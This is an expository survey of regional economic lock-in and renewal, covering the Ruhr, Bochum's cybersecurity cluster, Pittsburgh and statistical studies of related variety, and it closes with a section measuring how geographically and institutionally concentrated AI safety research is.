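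Hassink (2007), in *The Strength of Weak Lock-Ins*, found that lock-in was relatively weak in Westmünsterland, a textile area near the Dutch border, and that the region renewed its industry with reasonable success. The Ruhr, where lock-in was strong, is also in North Rhine-Westphalia and so had the same state government. The type of industry is therefore a more likely cause of the difference than anything peculiar to the state.

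Hassink adds that weak lock-in helped renewal, which in turn kept lock-in weak, presumably because people with other jobs to go to had less reason to defend the old ones. This is plausible, but it makes lock-in hard to measure afterwards. A researcher who visits a region after it has renewed itself will find few people defending the old industry, even if many did at first.

Textile regions can also become rigid, as Daegu in South Korea did. Cho and Hassink, in *Limits to locking-out through restructuring* (2009), judged that locally induced lock-in was fairly strong there and had made renewal fairly unsuccessful. The national government was also much more involved than in Westmünsterland. From 1999 it put a large amount of public money into Daegu's textile industry through the Milano Project, which was meant to turn the city into a centre of fashion and high-quality fabrics. Small firms can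 evidently form a coalition to defend their industry if a government is willing to pay for it.

Two cases in two countries can't separate the effect of government from other differences, such as wages, exports and when foreign competition arrived. Comparing places within one country removes some of those differences. *Path dependence and path plasticity* (Vissers and Dankbaar, 2013) studied three Dutch textile cities and found that both the reasons for decline and the responses to it varied from city to city. National policy and the world textile market can't explain that variation, so local factors must have mattered.

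State involvement does not always delay change. Evenhuis (2016), in *The Political Economy of Adaptation and Resilience in Old Industrial Regions*, compared South Saarland in Germany with Teesside in north-east England, two steel regions that went through a crisis in the 1970s and 1980s. South Saarland adapted, while Teesside was still struggling. Evenhuis attributes much of the difference to South Saarland's more consistent policies and sturdier local institutions. He also credits Germany's federal government and its more cooperative form of capitalism, in contrast to Britain's centralised state and freer markets.

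German companies, unions and officials worked closely together in South Saarland as well as in the Ruhr, and in South Saarland the cooperation seems to have helped. The usual account of political lock-in doesn't easily explain this. The effect may depend on what such a coalition uses its influence for. A council and a union can work together to keep a steelworks open for another ten years or to find a new employer for its site, and a map of their relations would look the same in either case.

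### Baden-Württemberg and the problem of early diagnosis

All these researchers already knew how their regions had turned out. Baden-Württemberg is a more useful test because researchers described it as partly locked in while it was still in trouble, and we can see what followed. By 1997, Hassink was reporting that researchers attributed the inflexibility of this former model region partly to functional and cognitive lock-in.

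The region then recovered. For most of the next 25 years it had one of the lowest unemployment rates in Germany, and its cars and machinery sold well around the world. The firms and the ties between them were largely the same as before. The researchers may have mistaken a deep recession for lock-in, the reverse of the mistake people in the Ruhr made. Or they may have been right at the time, and firms responded to the crisis by changing, for example by adopting lean production. Growing demand for expensive German cars, above all in China, may also have let the region prosper for two decades without having to change much.

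The third explanation has become more worrying since the move to electric cars. An electric car has no fuel injection, exhaust system or conventional gearbox, and many firms in Baden-Württemberg specialise in such parts. ZF, a Friedrichshafen supplier known for its gearboxes, announced in 2024 that it would cut up to 14,000 of its roughly 54,000 German jobs by the end of 2028. In September 2025 Bosch, whose head office is near Stuttgart, announced about 13,000 job cuts, mostly in Germany, in addition to about 9,000 it had already planned. These figures are company plans that include sites outside Baden-Württemberg, so they don't measure how many jobs the region has lost.

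Even large job cuts wouldn't show that the region is locked in. Bosch and ZF have both invested heavily in parts for electric cars, so their managers evidently saw the change coming. An electric drive has fewer parts than a petrol engine and gearbox, so a supplier could handle the switch perfectly and still need fewer people. Car sales in Europe have also been weak, and Chinese companies can build an electric car far more cheaply than European companies can. Showing lock-in would take more specific evidence, such as suppliers that had the money and skills to enter another industry but couldn't get land, loans or staff because the car makers blocked them.

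The present crisis also does not prove that the researchers of the 1990s were right. They did not say when the decline would come, so their diagnosis, like Pouder and St. John's theory of hot spots, could hardly be proved wrong. To test it, researchers would have to list the signs of lock-in, check many regions for them, and predict what would happen and by when. Apparently nobody did this in the 1990s.

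Such a test would probably produce many false alarms, because signs such as close ties, a dominant industry and a shared outlook are common in successful regions. Suppose that 10 out of 100 industrial regions are locked in, and that the signs appear in 9 of those 10 but also in 30 of the other 90. The test would flag 39 regions, of which only 9, or 23%, were locked in. A government might find the list useful for deciding where to investigate, but it would be a poor reason to break up the networks in all 39.

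## Statistical studies of related variety and regional diversification

Researchers need figures on many regions to learn how often regions like these manage to change, because a comparison of two can't show it. Official records list how many people work in each industry, but not who trusts whom or what managers believe. Most statistical studies therefore measure a region's mix of industries and leave out its networks and outlook.

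Many of these studies start from the writer Jane Jacobs's 1969 argument that cities grow by "adding new work to old". A town that makes bicycles already has people who can bend and weld metal tubes, so it is more likely to start making wheelchairs than medicines. Geographers have turned this idea into the principle of relatedness. Li and Neffke (2022), in *Evaluating the principle of relatedness*, describe it as the claim that an activity grows faster in a place where related activities are already common.

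If the principle holds, a declining industry can leave a region with the skills to start the next one and escape lock-in. The same skills also limit its choices. The bicycle town can move most easily into other metal goods, and a foreign rival with cheaper metalworkers may undercut the new industry as well as the old one.

### Two kinds of variety

*Related variety, unrelated variety and regional economic growth* (Frenken, van Oort and Verburg, 2007) points out two ways a region can benefit from having several industries. Firms can pick up ideas from other industries, which is easiest when the industries share some knowledge. Having several industries also spreads the risk of a fall in demand, but only if demand doesn't fall in all of them at once. For example, a travel company whose twenty destinations are all in Greece is not much safer than one with a single destination.

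Frenken and his colleagues distinguished related variety, meaning diversity among industries that draw on similar knowledge or skills, from unrelated variety, meaning diversity among industries that share little of either. They expected related variety to create jobs and unrelated variety to limit unemployment when demand fell.

To measure both, they used entropy, which rises as a region's jobs divide more evenly among more categories. The official classification gives each detailed industry a five-digit code, and industries whose codes begin with the same two digits form a broad sector. If P_g is the share of a region's jobs in broad sector g, unrelated variety is

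UV = Σ_g P_g log₂(1/P_g)

Related variety depends on how jobs divide within each sector. If p_i is the share of the region's jobs in detailed industry i, the entropy within sector g is

H_g = Σ_i (p_i/P_g) log₂(P_g/p_i)

where the sum covers only the industries in that sector. Related variety is the average of these values, weighted by the size of each sector:

RV = Σ_g P_g H_g

The table works this out, in bits, for three regions that each have four equally large industries.

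| The region's four industries | Unrelated variety | Related variety |
|---|---|---|
| All in one broad sector | 1 × log₂ 1 = 0 | 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 |
| Two in each of two sectors | 2 × ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 | 2 × ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 |
| One in each of four sectors | 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 | 4 × ¼ × log₂ 1 = 0 |

The two scores always add up to the entropy of the detailed industries, which is 2 bits in all three regions. With only four industries, a region can gain one kind of variety only by losing some of the other. A region with more industries can score high on both. For example, sixteen industries of equal size, four in each of four sectors, give 2 bits of each kind.

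### Jobs and unemployment in Dutch regions

Frenken and colleagues calculated both scores for 40 Dutch regions in 1996 and compared them with employment growth up to 2002. After allowing for investment, research spending, population density and the concentration of technologically similar industries, they found that a region whose related variety was one standard deviation above average had employment growth about 0.64 standard deviations above average. Unrelated variety made no detectable difference to employment growth, and neither did population density in the main model. They concluded that cities create jobs because of their related variety rather than their population density.

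Related variety was also associated with slower productivity growth, though not in every period they tested. This may be because ideas from a related industry lead to new products, which need new workers, whereas productivity often rises when a firm makes the same product with fewer people.

As expected, unemployment grew more slowly in regions with more unrelated variety. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations. It also appeared for 1997 to 2002 but not for 1996 to 2001, so the result depends on including 2002. The Dutch economy slowed around then, and the pattern may arise because spreading risk across unrelated industries helps only in bad years. It may also be due to chance, because the model used eight variables to explain differences among 40 regions.

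Neither finding bears directly on lock-in, which develops over decades. Frenken and his colleagues mention an argument by the economist Luigi Pasinetti that an economy has to keep adding new sectors to employ the people its old ones no longer need. This argument describes the problem of an old industrial region much more closely, but seven years of data were too few to test it.

### How Swedish regions gained and lost industries

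Neffke, Henning and Boschma (2011), in *How Do Regions Diversify over Time?*, followed 70 Swedish regions from 1969 to 2002. They had data on individual manufacturing plants, so they could judge how closely products were related by which ones the same plants made. Making two products in one plant presumably saves money, perhaps because both need the same machines or skills.

Some factories will make the same two products by chance, and researchers have to allow for this. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 factories make bicycle frames and 50 make wheelchairs. If the two products were unrelated, about five factories would make both. If 20 factories make both, the products are probably related.

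In Sweden, industries were more likely to enter a region that already had related industries, and unrelated industries were more likely to leave. The industries within each region stayed closely related even as many came and went. An earlier version of *How do regions diversify over time?* describes how the Linköping region's industries became more closely related over 30 years, as similar ones arrived and unrelated ones disappeared. *Agents of structural change* (Neffke, Hartog and colleagues, 2014) reports that other researchers have since found the same kind of diversification in Spain and the United States.

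These findings don't rule out regions often entering unrelated industries, because there may be many more of those to enter. Suppose a region could enter ten related industries, each with a 10% chance, and a hundred unrelated ones, each with a 1% chance. On average it would gain one of each, even though each related industry was ten times as likely to arrive.

Regions can also change a great deal by moving repeatedly into related industries. A town might go from bicycles to motorcycles, then to car parts, and then to industrial robots. Its industries would be closely related at every stage, even though hardly anyone would still be making bicycles by the end.

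A low rate of unrelated entry doesn't prove lock-in either, because the statistics look the same whether a better option was blocked or never available. The bicycle town may have no medicines industry because a local employer refused to sell a drug company a site, or because nobody there knows any pharmacology.

### Who brings unrelated work into a region

If regions usually move into industries related to the ones they already have, a region whose whole group of related industries is in trouble needs someone to introduce less related ones. In their later study, Neffke and colleagues used records of every worker in Sweden from 1994 to 2010 to find out who does this. They distinguished a change in a region's industries from a change in its underlying skills and resources. For example, web designers who start making computer games enter a new industry but need few new skills.

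Existing workplaces caused large shifts in employment as they grew, shrank or changed their line of business, but these shifts mostly made the region more specialised in what it already did. Unrelated activities came mainly from new workplaces, especially those whose founders were from outside the region.

Entrepreneurs were more likely than existing firms to start activities unrelated to the local economy, but their businesses were less likely to survive in regions with few related activities. Branches of larger firms had no such disadvantage, presumably because the parent company could supply what the region lacked. Entrepreneurs therefore changed regional economies most in the short run, but the branches of existing firms became more important over time. These results held whether the researchers measured relatedness by workers' skills, by trade between industries or by the official industry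 classification.

On this evidence, the land blockade in the Ruhr may have harmed the region beyond the jobs it turned away at the time, because large outside employers could have set up and sustained branches in unrelated industries. But outside firms choose where to invest and may avoid regions that are already declining. The Swedish figures show what outside firms did after they arrived, but not how a struggling region could attract them.

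Hassink and colleagues complain that research on relatedness has concentrated on local firms and neglected universities, governments and investment from elsewhere. They point out that innovative firms in related industries are plentiful mainly in leading regions, while weaker regions depend more on outside help.

A 2025 review by König and Brenner, summarised in Koschatzky and Hansmeier's *Structural and transformative change as central challenges for regional development* (2026), partly supports them. It covered case studies of 69 mature clusters. Of these, 33 declined, 15 renewed themselves, and 21 declined and then recovered, so just over half renewed themselves at some point. Universities and research institutes were the most important participants in renewal, while decline was associated with poor conditions in the industry or its market.

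Those proportions probably don't hold for clusters in general, because researchers tend to write about places where something dramatic happened. Many declining regions have universities, including the Ruhr since the 1960s, so we would also need to know how often a region had a university that made no difference.

### Problems with measuring relatedness

*Related Variety and Regional Development* (Bathelt and Storper, 2023) is the most thorough critique of this research. It objects that official classifications group industries by what their products are for rather than by the knowledge needed to make them. The Dutch measure would count carmaking and metalworking as unrelated if they fall in different broad sectors, even though carmakers depend heavily on metalworkers. Frenken and his colleagues acknowledged that their results were sensitive to the classification.

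Bathelt and Storper also show that related variety can't distinguish one big cluster from ten small ones. Suppose each cluster consists of ten equally large industries in its own broad sector. A city with one such cluster has a related variety of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and so does a city with ten. But a collapse in one sector would ruin the first city and eliminate a tenth of the jobs in the second. This is a good reason not to use related variety alone, but the objection is weaker if researchers also report unrelated variety, which is 0 in the first city and about 3.3 bits in the second.

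Relatedness can be measured without the official industry classification by counting which products are made in the same factories, but such counts reflect past production. A count from the 1960s could not have shown that electronics would replace photographic film. *Dynamic recombinant relatedness and its role for regional innovation*, a study of Swedish regions between 1991 and 2010, found that measures of relatedness predicted innovation better when they included indirect links between industries and allowed those links to change over time.

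Counting which industries occur in the same region can also mislead researchers about which industries are related. Li and Neffke give the example of ski resorts and hydroelectric power stations. These are often neighbours, probably because both need mountains, but hardly any company runs both, and experience with one is little help with the other.

Li and Neffke tested how much such choices matter by trying tens of thousands of ways to measure relatedness, using data for 927 American cities and 415 industries. They judged each by how well it predicted figures they had held back. Many worked well, but 10 to 20% did no better than measures that assigned relatedness at random. A researcher who tries several methods and reports the best one could therefore easily exaggerate the effect.

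Relatedness also predicted the location of mines and public services, which researchers usually leave out because their location depends little on local skills. The usual explanation, that related industries share skills, is therefore incomplete.

Relatedness was also much better at predicting where industries already were than where they would grow. This seriously limits its use for studying lock-in, where the question is what could grow next in an old industrial region. The weakness may come partly from the data, since the business records that Li and Neffke used are less reliable for changes in employment than for its level.

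### Results that differ between countries and methods

Bathelt and Storper reviewed the 30 most-cited studies of related variety. About as many reported a clearly positive effect on regional growth as reported no effect or a negative one. The studies cover different countries and periods, and some measure productivity or innovation while others count jobs, so their disagreement is hard to explain.

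City size may be part of the answer. In American metropolitan areas, both kinds of variety rise with population, because a big city has room for many industries in many sectors. If big cities grew faster for some other reason, studies that ignored size would attribute that growth to related variety. Only four of the 30 studies controlled for a measure of size such as population. Many used population density, as Frenken and his colleagues did, but a densely populated region isn't necessarily a large one. In the Netherlands the two kinds of variety were almost uncorrelated, so size can't have had a strong effect on both. It may still have affected related variety, which was highest in densely populated areas.

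The results also depend on the method. Bathelt and Storper describe a study of American metropolitan areas in which Buchholz and Bathelt first used the Dutch approach. Cities with more related variety in 2010 gained more jobs by 2017, much as in the Netherlands. Buchholz and Bathelt then tested whether changes in a city's variety went with changes in its employment, which helps to rule out lasting differences between cities, such as climate or a famous university, as the explanation. In this test, the effect of related variety was no longer statistically significant.

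This second test is stricter, but it may have been too strict, because a city's mix of industries changes so little in seven years that even a real effect would be hard to detect. The first test could show an effect where none exists, because a city that is already prosperous may attract a variety of related firms.

The best kind of variety may also depend on the kind of innovation a region needs. Castaldi, Frenken and Los (2015), in *Related Variety, Unrelated Variety and Technological Breakthroughs*, studied patents in US states between 1977 and 1999. Related variety was associated with more innovation in general, while unrelated variety was associated with more breakthroughs, which they identified by how often later patents cited them. A policy that promotes only related industries may therefore deprive a region of the unusual combinations it needs for a major change of direction.

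### Whether governments can create variety

These doubts matter because governments already use the idea. The European Union's smart specialisation policy encourages regions to build on their existing strengths, and Frenken and his colleagues recommended that governments support spin-offs and new niches instead of betting on one new sector. This seems sensible, since spin-offs can use skills that local people already have. But a correlation between variety and growth doesn't show that paying for more variety would produce growth. If prosperity attracts variety, subsidising ten kinds of engineering firm may not make a region more prosperous.

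Daegu's renewal through the Milano Project was fairly unsuccessful, even though fashion is closely related to textiles. Public support worked better in Germany, where Hassink and his colleagues credit governments with helping to build an offshore wind industry on the skills of existing turbine makers. Relatedness alone can't explain why northern German regions moved at different speeds, which Hassink and his colleagues attribute partly to some local officials doing more than others.

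Li and Neffke propose a more modest use for the statistics. They suggest that when an industry seems to suit a region but is surprisingly small there, officials should ask what is holding it back before they pay anyone to expand it. The measure may be wrong, the industry may need something the region lacks, or local people may have created an obstacle. In the Ruhr of the 1960s, these industries might well have included branches of engineering that could have employed former miners and steelworkers. Anyone who asked why so few large engineering firms had come would soon have heard that the coal and steel companies were refusing to sell their land.

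## Histories of renewal: how old industrial regions built new industries

A region's existing industries affect which new ones are likely to grow there, but somebody has to start them. Histories of old industrial regions can show who started new industries, who paid, and how long it took. The Ruhr is a good place to begin because geographers took their idea of lock-in from it, and it has spent sixty years trying to build new industries.

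### Five ways an industrial region can change

*Innovation policies for regional structural change* (Isaksen, Tödtling and Trippl, 2016) distinguishes five forms of path development, where a path is the course an industry follows in a region over time.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | An existing industry continues with small improvements | A steelworks makes the same sheet steel with slightly less coal |
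| Upgrading | An existing industry changes direction by adopting new technology or a new way of organising work | Metalworking firms start to use lasers |
| Branching | People use the skills of existing industries to enter a related one | Machinery makers in Upper Austria move into environmental technology |
| Importation | An industry that already exists elsewhere arrives | Foreign car companies set up in the Austrian region of Styria |
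| Creation | An entirely new industry grows from new science or a new business model | Biotechnology firms grow up around medical research in Vienna |

A locked-in region keeps extending its old path when one of the other four would pay better.

Hassink and colleagues point out that geographers have not agreed on these terms. Some use "path creation" for the rise of any industry new to a region, including by branching or importation. The term has that broader meaning below.

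Renewal often takes several forms at once. Styria's car industry grew from foreign investment, local metal firms that diversified, and the region's own experience of making cars. Vienna's biotechnology industry relied on both foreign firms and local medical science.

In all five forms, an industry either survives in a region or arrives there. *The dark side of regional industrial path development* (Blažek, Květoň and colleagues, 2019) adds three trajectories of decline, which it says researchers had largely ignored. An industry may shrink (contraction), move into less valuable work (downgrading), or leave for another region (delocalisation). Research on these trajectories is still at an early stage, and *Breaking out of old paths?* (Trippl, Benner and Kastrup, 2025) proposes an agenda for it.

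A region can decline and renew itself at the same time. If a car-parts town loses 5,000 jobs at its old factories and gains 300 at a software company, a history of the software company will describe a success, even though the town has lost 4,700 jobs overall.

### The Ruhr's search for new employers

In the 1960s and 1970s, governments tried to bring new manufacturers to the Ruhr. Hospers, in *Breaking Out from Lock-In*, judges these attempts largely unsuccessful. He thinks the region did better from the 1980s, when it began to use expertise from its old industries to develop fields such as environmental technology, energy and industrial tourism.

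The land blockade gave few unrelated industries the chance to set up in the Ruhr, so the early failures don't show that such industries could not survive there. Opel did get a site and built cars in Bochum from 1962 until 2014, which is a long time for a car factory to operate. When the factory closed, the city had to look for a large employer again.

The other big investment of the 1960s was in universities. The state founded Ruhr University Bochum in 1962, and the region now has 22 universities and universities of applied sciences and more than 60 research institutes. Their student numbers and outside research funding are about average for the region's population, so the Ruhr has only caught up with the rest of Germany in this respect.

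According to Potratz, the 1979 Ruhr programme provided 7 billion marks over four years for retraining, new technology, infrastructure, urban development and cultural projects. In the late 1980s a second programme, for coal and steel regions, had only 2 billion marks for a similar period. With less money to distribute, the state government changed its methods and asked local people to propose and agree on projects at regional conferences.

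Councils, unions, chambers of commerce and labour offices formed the core of every conference. The economics ministry had suggested also inviting environmental, women's and cultural groups, but left the choice to each region. Potratz found that the membership reflected the existing balance of power rather than the aims of the programme. Organisations that had defended coal and steel therefore had a large say in what should replace them. These organisations may well have wanted new industries by then, but people who hoped to start one were not guaranteed a place at the conferences.

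#### Environmental technology and the Emscher Park exhibition

Environmental technology is the Ruhr's main example of branching. Isaksen and colleagues trace the industry in North Rhine-Westphalia to firms that already worked in engineering, materials and machinery. The skills might carry over because an engineer who has pumped water out of mines or removed dust from furnace gases can do similar work for a city or a chemical company.

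The region also had plenty of damage to repair. The river Emscher, which crosses the northern Ruhr, had served as an open sewer because subsidence from mining would have broken underground pipes. From 1989 to 1999, the state ran the Emscher Park International Building Exhibition, a programme to restore the landscape and find new uses for industrial sites. For example, it turned a disused ironworks in Duisburg into a public park where visitors can climb a blast furnace.

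*High-Tech Left Behind?* (Butzin and Flögel, 2022) lists the exhibition among policies for identity and wellbeing. It would be unfair to judge such a programme only by the jobs it created, but for the same reason the programme is weak evidence that the region replaced its lost industries. Jobs in environmental technology are also hard to count because official statistics spread them over many categories, from machinery to waste disposal.

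Hospers and Timmerman conclude from the Ruhr that building on tradition succeeds more often than chasing the latest trends. The history supports this only weakly, because other things had changed by the 1980s besides the choice of industry. The state had begun to buy up derelict land, the universities had produced twenty years of graduates, and governments across Europe were tightening their pollution laws. An industry unrelated to the region's traditional ones might also have done better in the 1980s than in the 1960s.

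### Cybersecurity in Bochum

The Ruhr also has a newer industry, cybersecurity, that owes very little to coal or steel. Butzin and Flögel interviewed 53 people in and around its firms and traced the cluster to a chance meeting between Horst Görtz, who had built a successful cybersecurity business, and Ruhr University Bochum's head of internationalisation. Görtz was looking for a university that would teach IT security, do advanced research in it and encourage people to start companies. The university's rector took up the idea at once.

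Görtz gave 20 million marks, or about €10 million, which paid for four professorships, a building, a network organisation and the first start-up. The Horst Görtz Institute opened in 2002 in the faculty of electrical engineering because the university had no computer science department until 2021. Butzin and Flögel say that all this happened quickly and without much planning, and that the first professors had a lot of freedom.

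The institute has produced about one new company a year. Google, Rohde & Schwarz and Bosch each bought one of the first three, which were founded between 2005 and 2011. The company Google bought moved to Zurich. Bosch kept the one it bought, ESCRYPT, in Bochum and moved the rest of its cybersecurity business there, largely because of the supply of graduates. Money from these sales helped finance later start-ups.

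By 2020 the region had 80 cybersecurity companies, most with fewer than 50 employees. Several are moving to the 70-hectare site of the old Opel factory, where new users had bought 73% of the land within seven years.

#### Excellent research and few jobs

In a ranking of computer science departments worldwide, the Görtz institute came ninth for security and cryptography between 2011 and 2020. Bochum's newer Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy came 29th. Employment has been much less impressive:

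| | Share of private-sector jobs in cybersecurity, 2020 | Growth in those jobs, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | 0.39% | 61% |
| Munich area | 1.35% | 68% |
| Germany | 0.47% | 72% |

Official statistics have no category for cybersecurity, so these figures describe a weighted group of IT industries. They also leave out universities and public research institutes, but they still give an idea of the scale. If jobs grew by 61% over twelve years to reach 0.39% of the region's total, the added jobs make up about 0.15% of that total, or roughly one job in 700, far fewer than the mines lost.

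The cluster also depends on public money. One interviewee estimated that the institute had used more than €100 million of permanent public funding, about ten times Görtz's gift. Butzin and Flögel argue that most of the cluster's public money comes from national and European competitions and would otherwise have gone to other regions. That is a good argument from the Ruhr's point of view, but a federal minister would also have to consider whether the money would have achieved more elsewhere.

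Butzin and Flögel had some stake in the cluster, because their research was part of a government-funded project to develop a strategy for it. Most of their interviewees worked in the cluster or promoted it. This could have biased their account of local pride, but they also published the unflattering job figures.

#### Whether renewal has to be related

An old industrial region can build an industry unrelated to its old ones, as Bochum did. Few researchers deny this. The Swedish statistics showed that related industries were more likely to arrive than unrelated ones, which is consistent with an unrelated one arriving in Bochum.

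How closely cybersecurity was related to the Ruhr's existing industries and skills also depends on the starting date. It had almost nothing in common with the region's economy in 1957. By 2000, Bochum had a strong faculty of electrical engineering, Dortmund had taught computer science since 1972, and the Bochum company G DATA had been selling anti-virus software since the late 1980s. Governments had created some of these skills decades earlier, when nobody could have known that cybersecurity would need them.

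This is a good example of what Grabher meant by redundancy. In 1965 a coal region had little immediate use for much of what a full university teaches, and a government concerned only with the next ten years might have built a larger mining college instead. Butzin and Flögel warn universities in struggling regions against such "over-adaptation" to local firms, because teaching and studying only what those firms want may help to lock the region in.

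The warning seems right, but we can't tell from one success how often such an investment succeeds. Bochum's success depended on a donor who was looking for a university, professors who wanted to start companies, and a market that grew much faster than most people expected. Butzin and Flögel themselves say it involved substantial luck.

### Pittsburgh after steel

Pittsburgh is the usual American example of a steel city that recovered through universities, health care and robotics. Carnegie Mellon University founded its Robotics Institute in 1979, just before the steel industry collapsed, so here too the research began before the region badly needed a new industry. The Pittsburgh area lost well over 100,000 manufacturing jobs in the following decade. Its largest employer is now UPMC, a hospital group with headquarters in the tower that U.S. Steel built as its own head office.

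The area's total employment eventually passed its late-1970s level, so the lost jobs were replaced in number. But many of the people who had lost their jobs no longer lived there. The city's population fell from about 677,000 in 1950 to 303,000 in 2020. Some residents had only moved to the suburbs, but the whole metropolitan area also had fewer people in 2020 than in 1970.

When people leave a region, a falling unemployment rate exaggerates the recovery. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs, 60,000 of them move away, and the other 40,000 find new work locally. Unemployment returns to its old level, although the region has replaced only 40% of the jobs.

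How much Pittsburgh renewed itself also depends on which jobs count. Health care grew in almost every American city during these decades, so Pittsburgh would have gained many hospital jobs whatever its leaders did. Robotics is better evidence of a new industry because its firms compete with firms elsewhere and bring in money from outside the region, but it employs far fewer people than the hospitals.

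Some researchers think struggling regions should focus less on such export industries and more on what they call the foundational economy, meaning local services such as health, education, water and transport. These provide steady work almost everywhere and improve people's lives directly. Butzin and Flögel object that German councils get most of their own tax revenue from a business tax that publicly run services don't pay. A town that relied on those services alone would struggle to pay for its share of them. This argument is specific to German taxes, but Pittsburgh's big non-profit hospitals and universities are also exempt from most property tax.

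### Who started the new industries

Grillitsch and Sotarauta (2018), in *Regional Growth Paths*, ask why some regions grow more than others that have similar industries, resources and infrastructure. They attribute part of the difference to three kinds of action, all of which they think a new industry needs:

- **Innovative entrepreneurship.** Someone sees an opportunity and takes the risk of pursuing it.
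- **Institutional entrepreneurship.** Someone changes rules or organisations so that the new activity can take hold.
- **Place leadership.** Someone brings people together and gets them to pool their money, powers and skills.

Bochum had all three. Görtz and the founders of the start-ups took the risks. The rector and the electrical engineers made room for a subject that had no department. The city assigned staff to cybersecurity and helped to pay for a network organisation. Outsiders were important, as they were in Sweden. Görtz provided much of the early impetus, and Bosch later brought in a whole division.

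Grillitsch and Sotarauta also introduce the idea of an opportunity space, the range of futures open to a region at a given time. They picture it as a funnel whose width depends on the region's industries and institutions, and on what people there can imagine and are able to pursue. The idea helps explain how two towns with similar resources can develop differently. It also allows a more exact definition of cognitive lock-in, as people seeing fewer possible futures than their region has.

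Isaksen and colleagues add that neither entrepreneurs nor supporting organisations are enough on their own. A start-up in a new field may find no suitable graduates or lenders. Good colleges and research institutes usually suit the industries that already exist, so strengthening them mainly helps those industries continue. They recommend that governments support new firms and adapt the surrounding organisations at the same time, as Bochum more or less did by accident.

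Renewal is hard to explain by leadership because people also lead the defence of old industries, as they did in the Ruhr and Youngstown. Established firms may also support one change while resisting another. In Austria's car industry, they have promoted digital technology but held back the move away from petrol and diesel.

Historians also tend to recognise far-sighted leaders by their results. If cybersecurity had remained a small specialism, they might now regard Görtz's gift as a rich man's hobby. A fair test would have to identify such leaders before anyone knows the outcome, as with the signs of lock-in.

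### What the success stories leave out

Researchers' preference for dramatic cases can make a policy look far more successful than it is. Suppose that 100 old industrial regions build research institutes and 10 of them gain a new industry. If researchers write up eight of the successes and nine of the failures, the policy will appear to have worked in 8 of the 17 published cases (47%), when the true rate was 10%.

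It helps to study regions chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out. Koschatzky and Hansmeier describe one such study, based on 37 interviews in ten struggling German regions that had received federal money for innovation. The funded projects brought some jobs, income and publicity, but they improved existing industries rather than changing what the regions did. Progress often depended on a few people, and the regions had to bring in much of the expertise from outside.

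This is a useful corrective, especially because the regions had already won funding and so were probably among the better organised. But the projects were fairly recent, and the Görtz institute would not have looked like the start of a new industry after five years either.

Whether a region's restructuring looks successful also depends on what it is compared with. The DGB says that the Ruhr managed its restructuring well compared with coal and steel regions abroad. The Ruhr still has lower output and income per head and higher unemployment than the rest of Germany. Both statements are true, but neither shows what would have happened to the Ruhr without its universities and programmes.

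Even a real recovery may come too late for the people who lost their jobs, or require skills they don't have. A miner who was 40 when demand for the Ruhr's coal began to fall in 1958 would have been 84 when the Görtz institute opened. Cybersecurity mostly employs highly skilled people, so it could not have offered him much even if it had arrived earlier. Researchers have only begun to examine how renewal affects such workers, and *Geographies of sustainable innovation and regional restructuring* lists the economic and social outcomes of restructuring among the subjects that still need study.

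In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania's employment records to follow long-serving workers who had lost their jobs at struggling firms, many of them in the early 1980s. About six years later, these workers still earned roughly 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Robotics research had begun in Pittsburgh by then, but it could do little for a steelworker in his fifties. Early retirement, which did not depend on any new industry, spared many of the Ruhr's miners such losses.

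## Measurements of concentration in AI safety research

AI safety research studies how people could misuse advanced AI systems and how those systems could act against their makers' intentions. It includes technical work on training, testing and understanding these systems, and work on the rules that companies and governments should follow.

The Ruhr has a record of more than a century, but AI safety was a tiny field until about 2022. It is too young for anyone to observe a decline or a renewal, so researchers can only measure how concentrated it is. People in the field may live in the same place, depend on the same money, work with the same people or hold the same ideas, and evidence for one of these kinds of concentration is not evidence for the others. Researchers who share a building in Berkeley could disagree about everything, for example, while researchers on five continents could all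 apply a theory they had read in the same paper.

### Where the organisations are

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of AI safety researchers by city. The percentages that circulate online come from machine-compiled pages. The best substitute is a September 2025 list of about 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, with rough estimates of their staff numbers. The list has no addresses, but the head offices of the largest organisations are well known.

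Six of the technical entries have at least 25 staff. The AI company Anthropic (40), the testing organisation METR (31) and the start-up Goodfire (29) have their head offices in the Bay Area. The British government's AI Security Institute (50) and Google DeepMind (30) have theirs in London, and Apart Research (40) works mainly online. Among these organisations, the Bay Area leads London by only 100 staff to 80. Many of the smaller ones are in Berkeley, so a full count would probably show a bigger lead. Head offices are only a rough guide to where people work, since Google DeepMind has safety researchers in California and Anthropic has some in London.

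Work on policy looks much less Californian. The four largest non-technical entries are the European Union's AI Office in Brussels and three British organisations.

### How many people and how many papers

The list adds up to about 1,100 full-time staff, of whom roughly 600 do technical work. A similar estimate for 2022 came to 400. Nearly two thirds of the technical organisations date from 2022 or later.

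A researcher at one of the listed organisations objected that this count includes only people at dedicated AI safety organisations. It misses university researchers who don't use the label, and many Chinese groups. The list shows 10 technical staff at the researcher's own centre, which had about 18. Other errors make the count too high. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other.

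The definition of safety research affects the count more than these slips do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series, puts the staff working on "iterative alignment" at more than 500 "in some sense". This means improving a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output, and most AI companies have teams that do it. The list of organisations includes only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Whether the field has 600 technical researchers or well over 1,000 depends largely on whether iterative alignment teams count as doing safety research or ordinary product development.

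Conference papers give a clearer picture of growth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how rarely safety research considers harm to Black people, found that the number of safety papers accepted at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, which is a better measure because the conferences nearly tripled in size.

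A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. It first picked out possible safety papers, then checked whether safety was at least one of each paper's main goals. A second model agreed with this check for 85% of papers, but since most papers pass, two models would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

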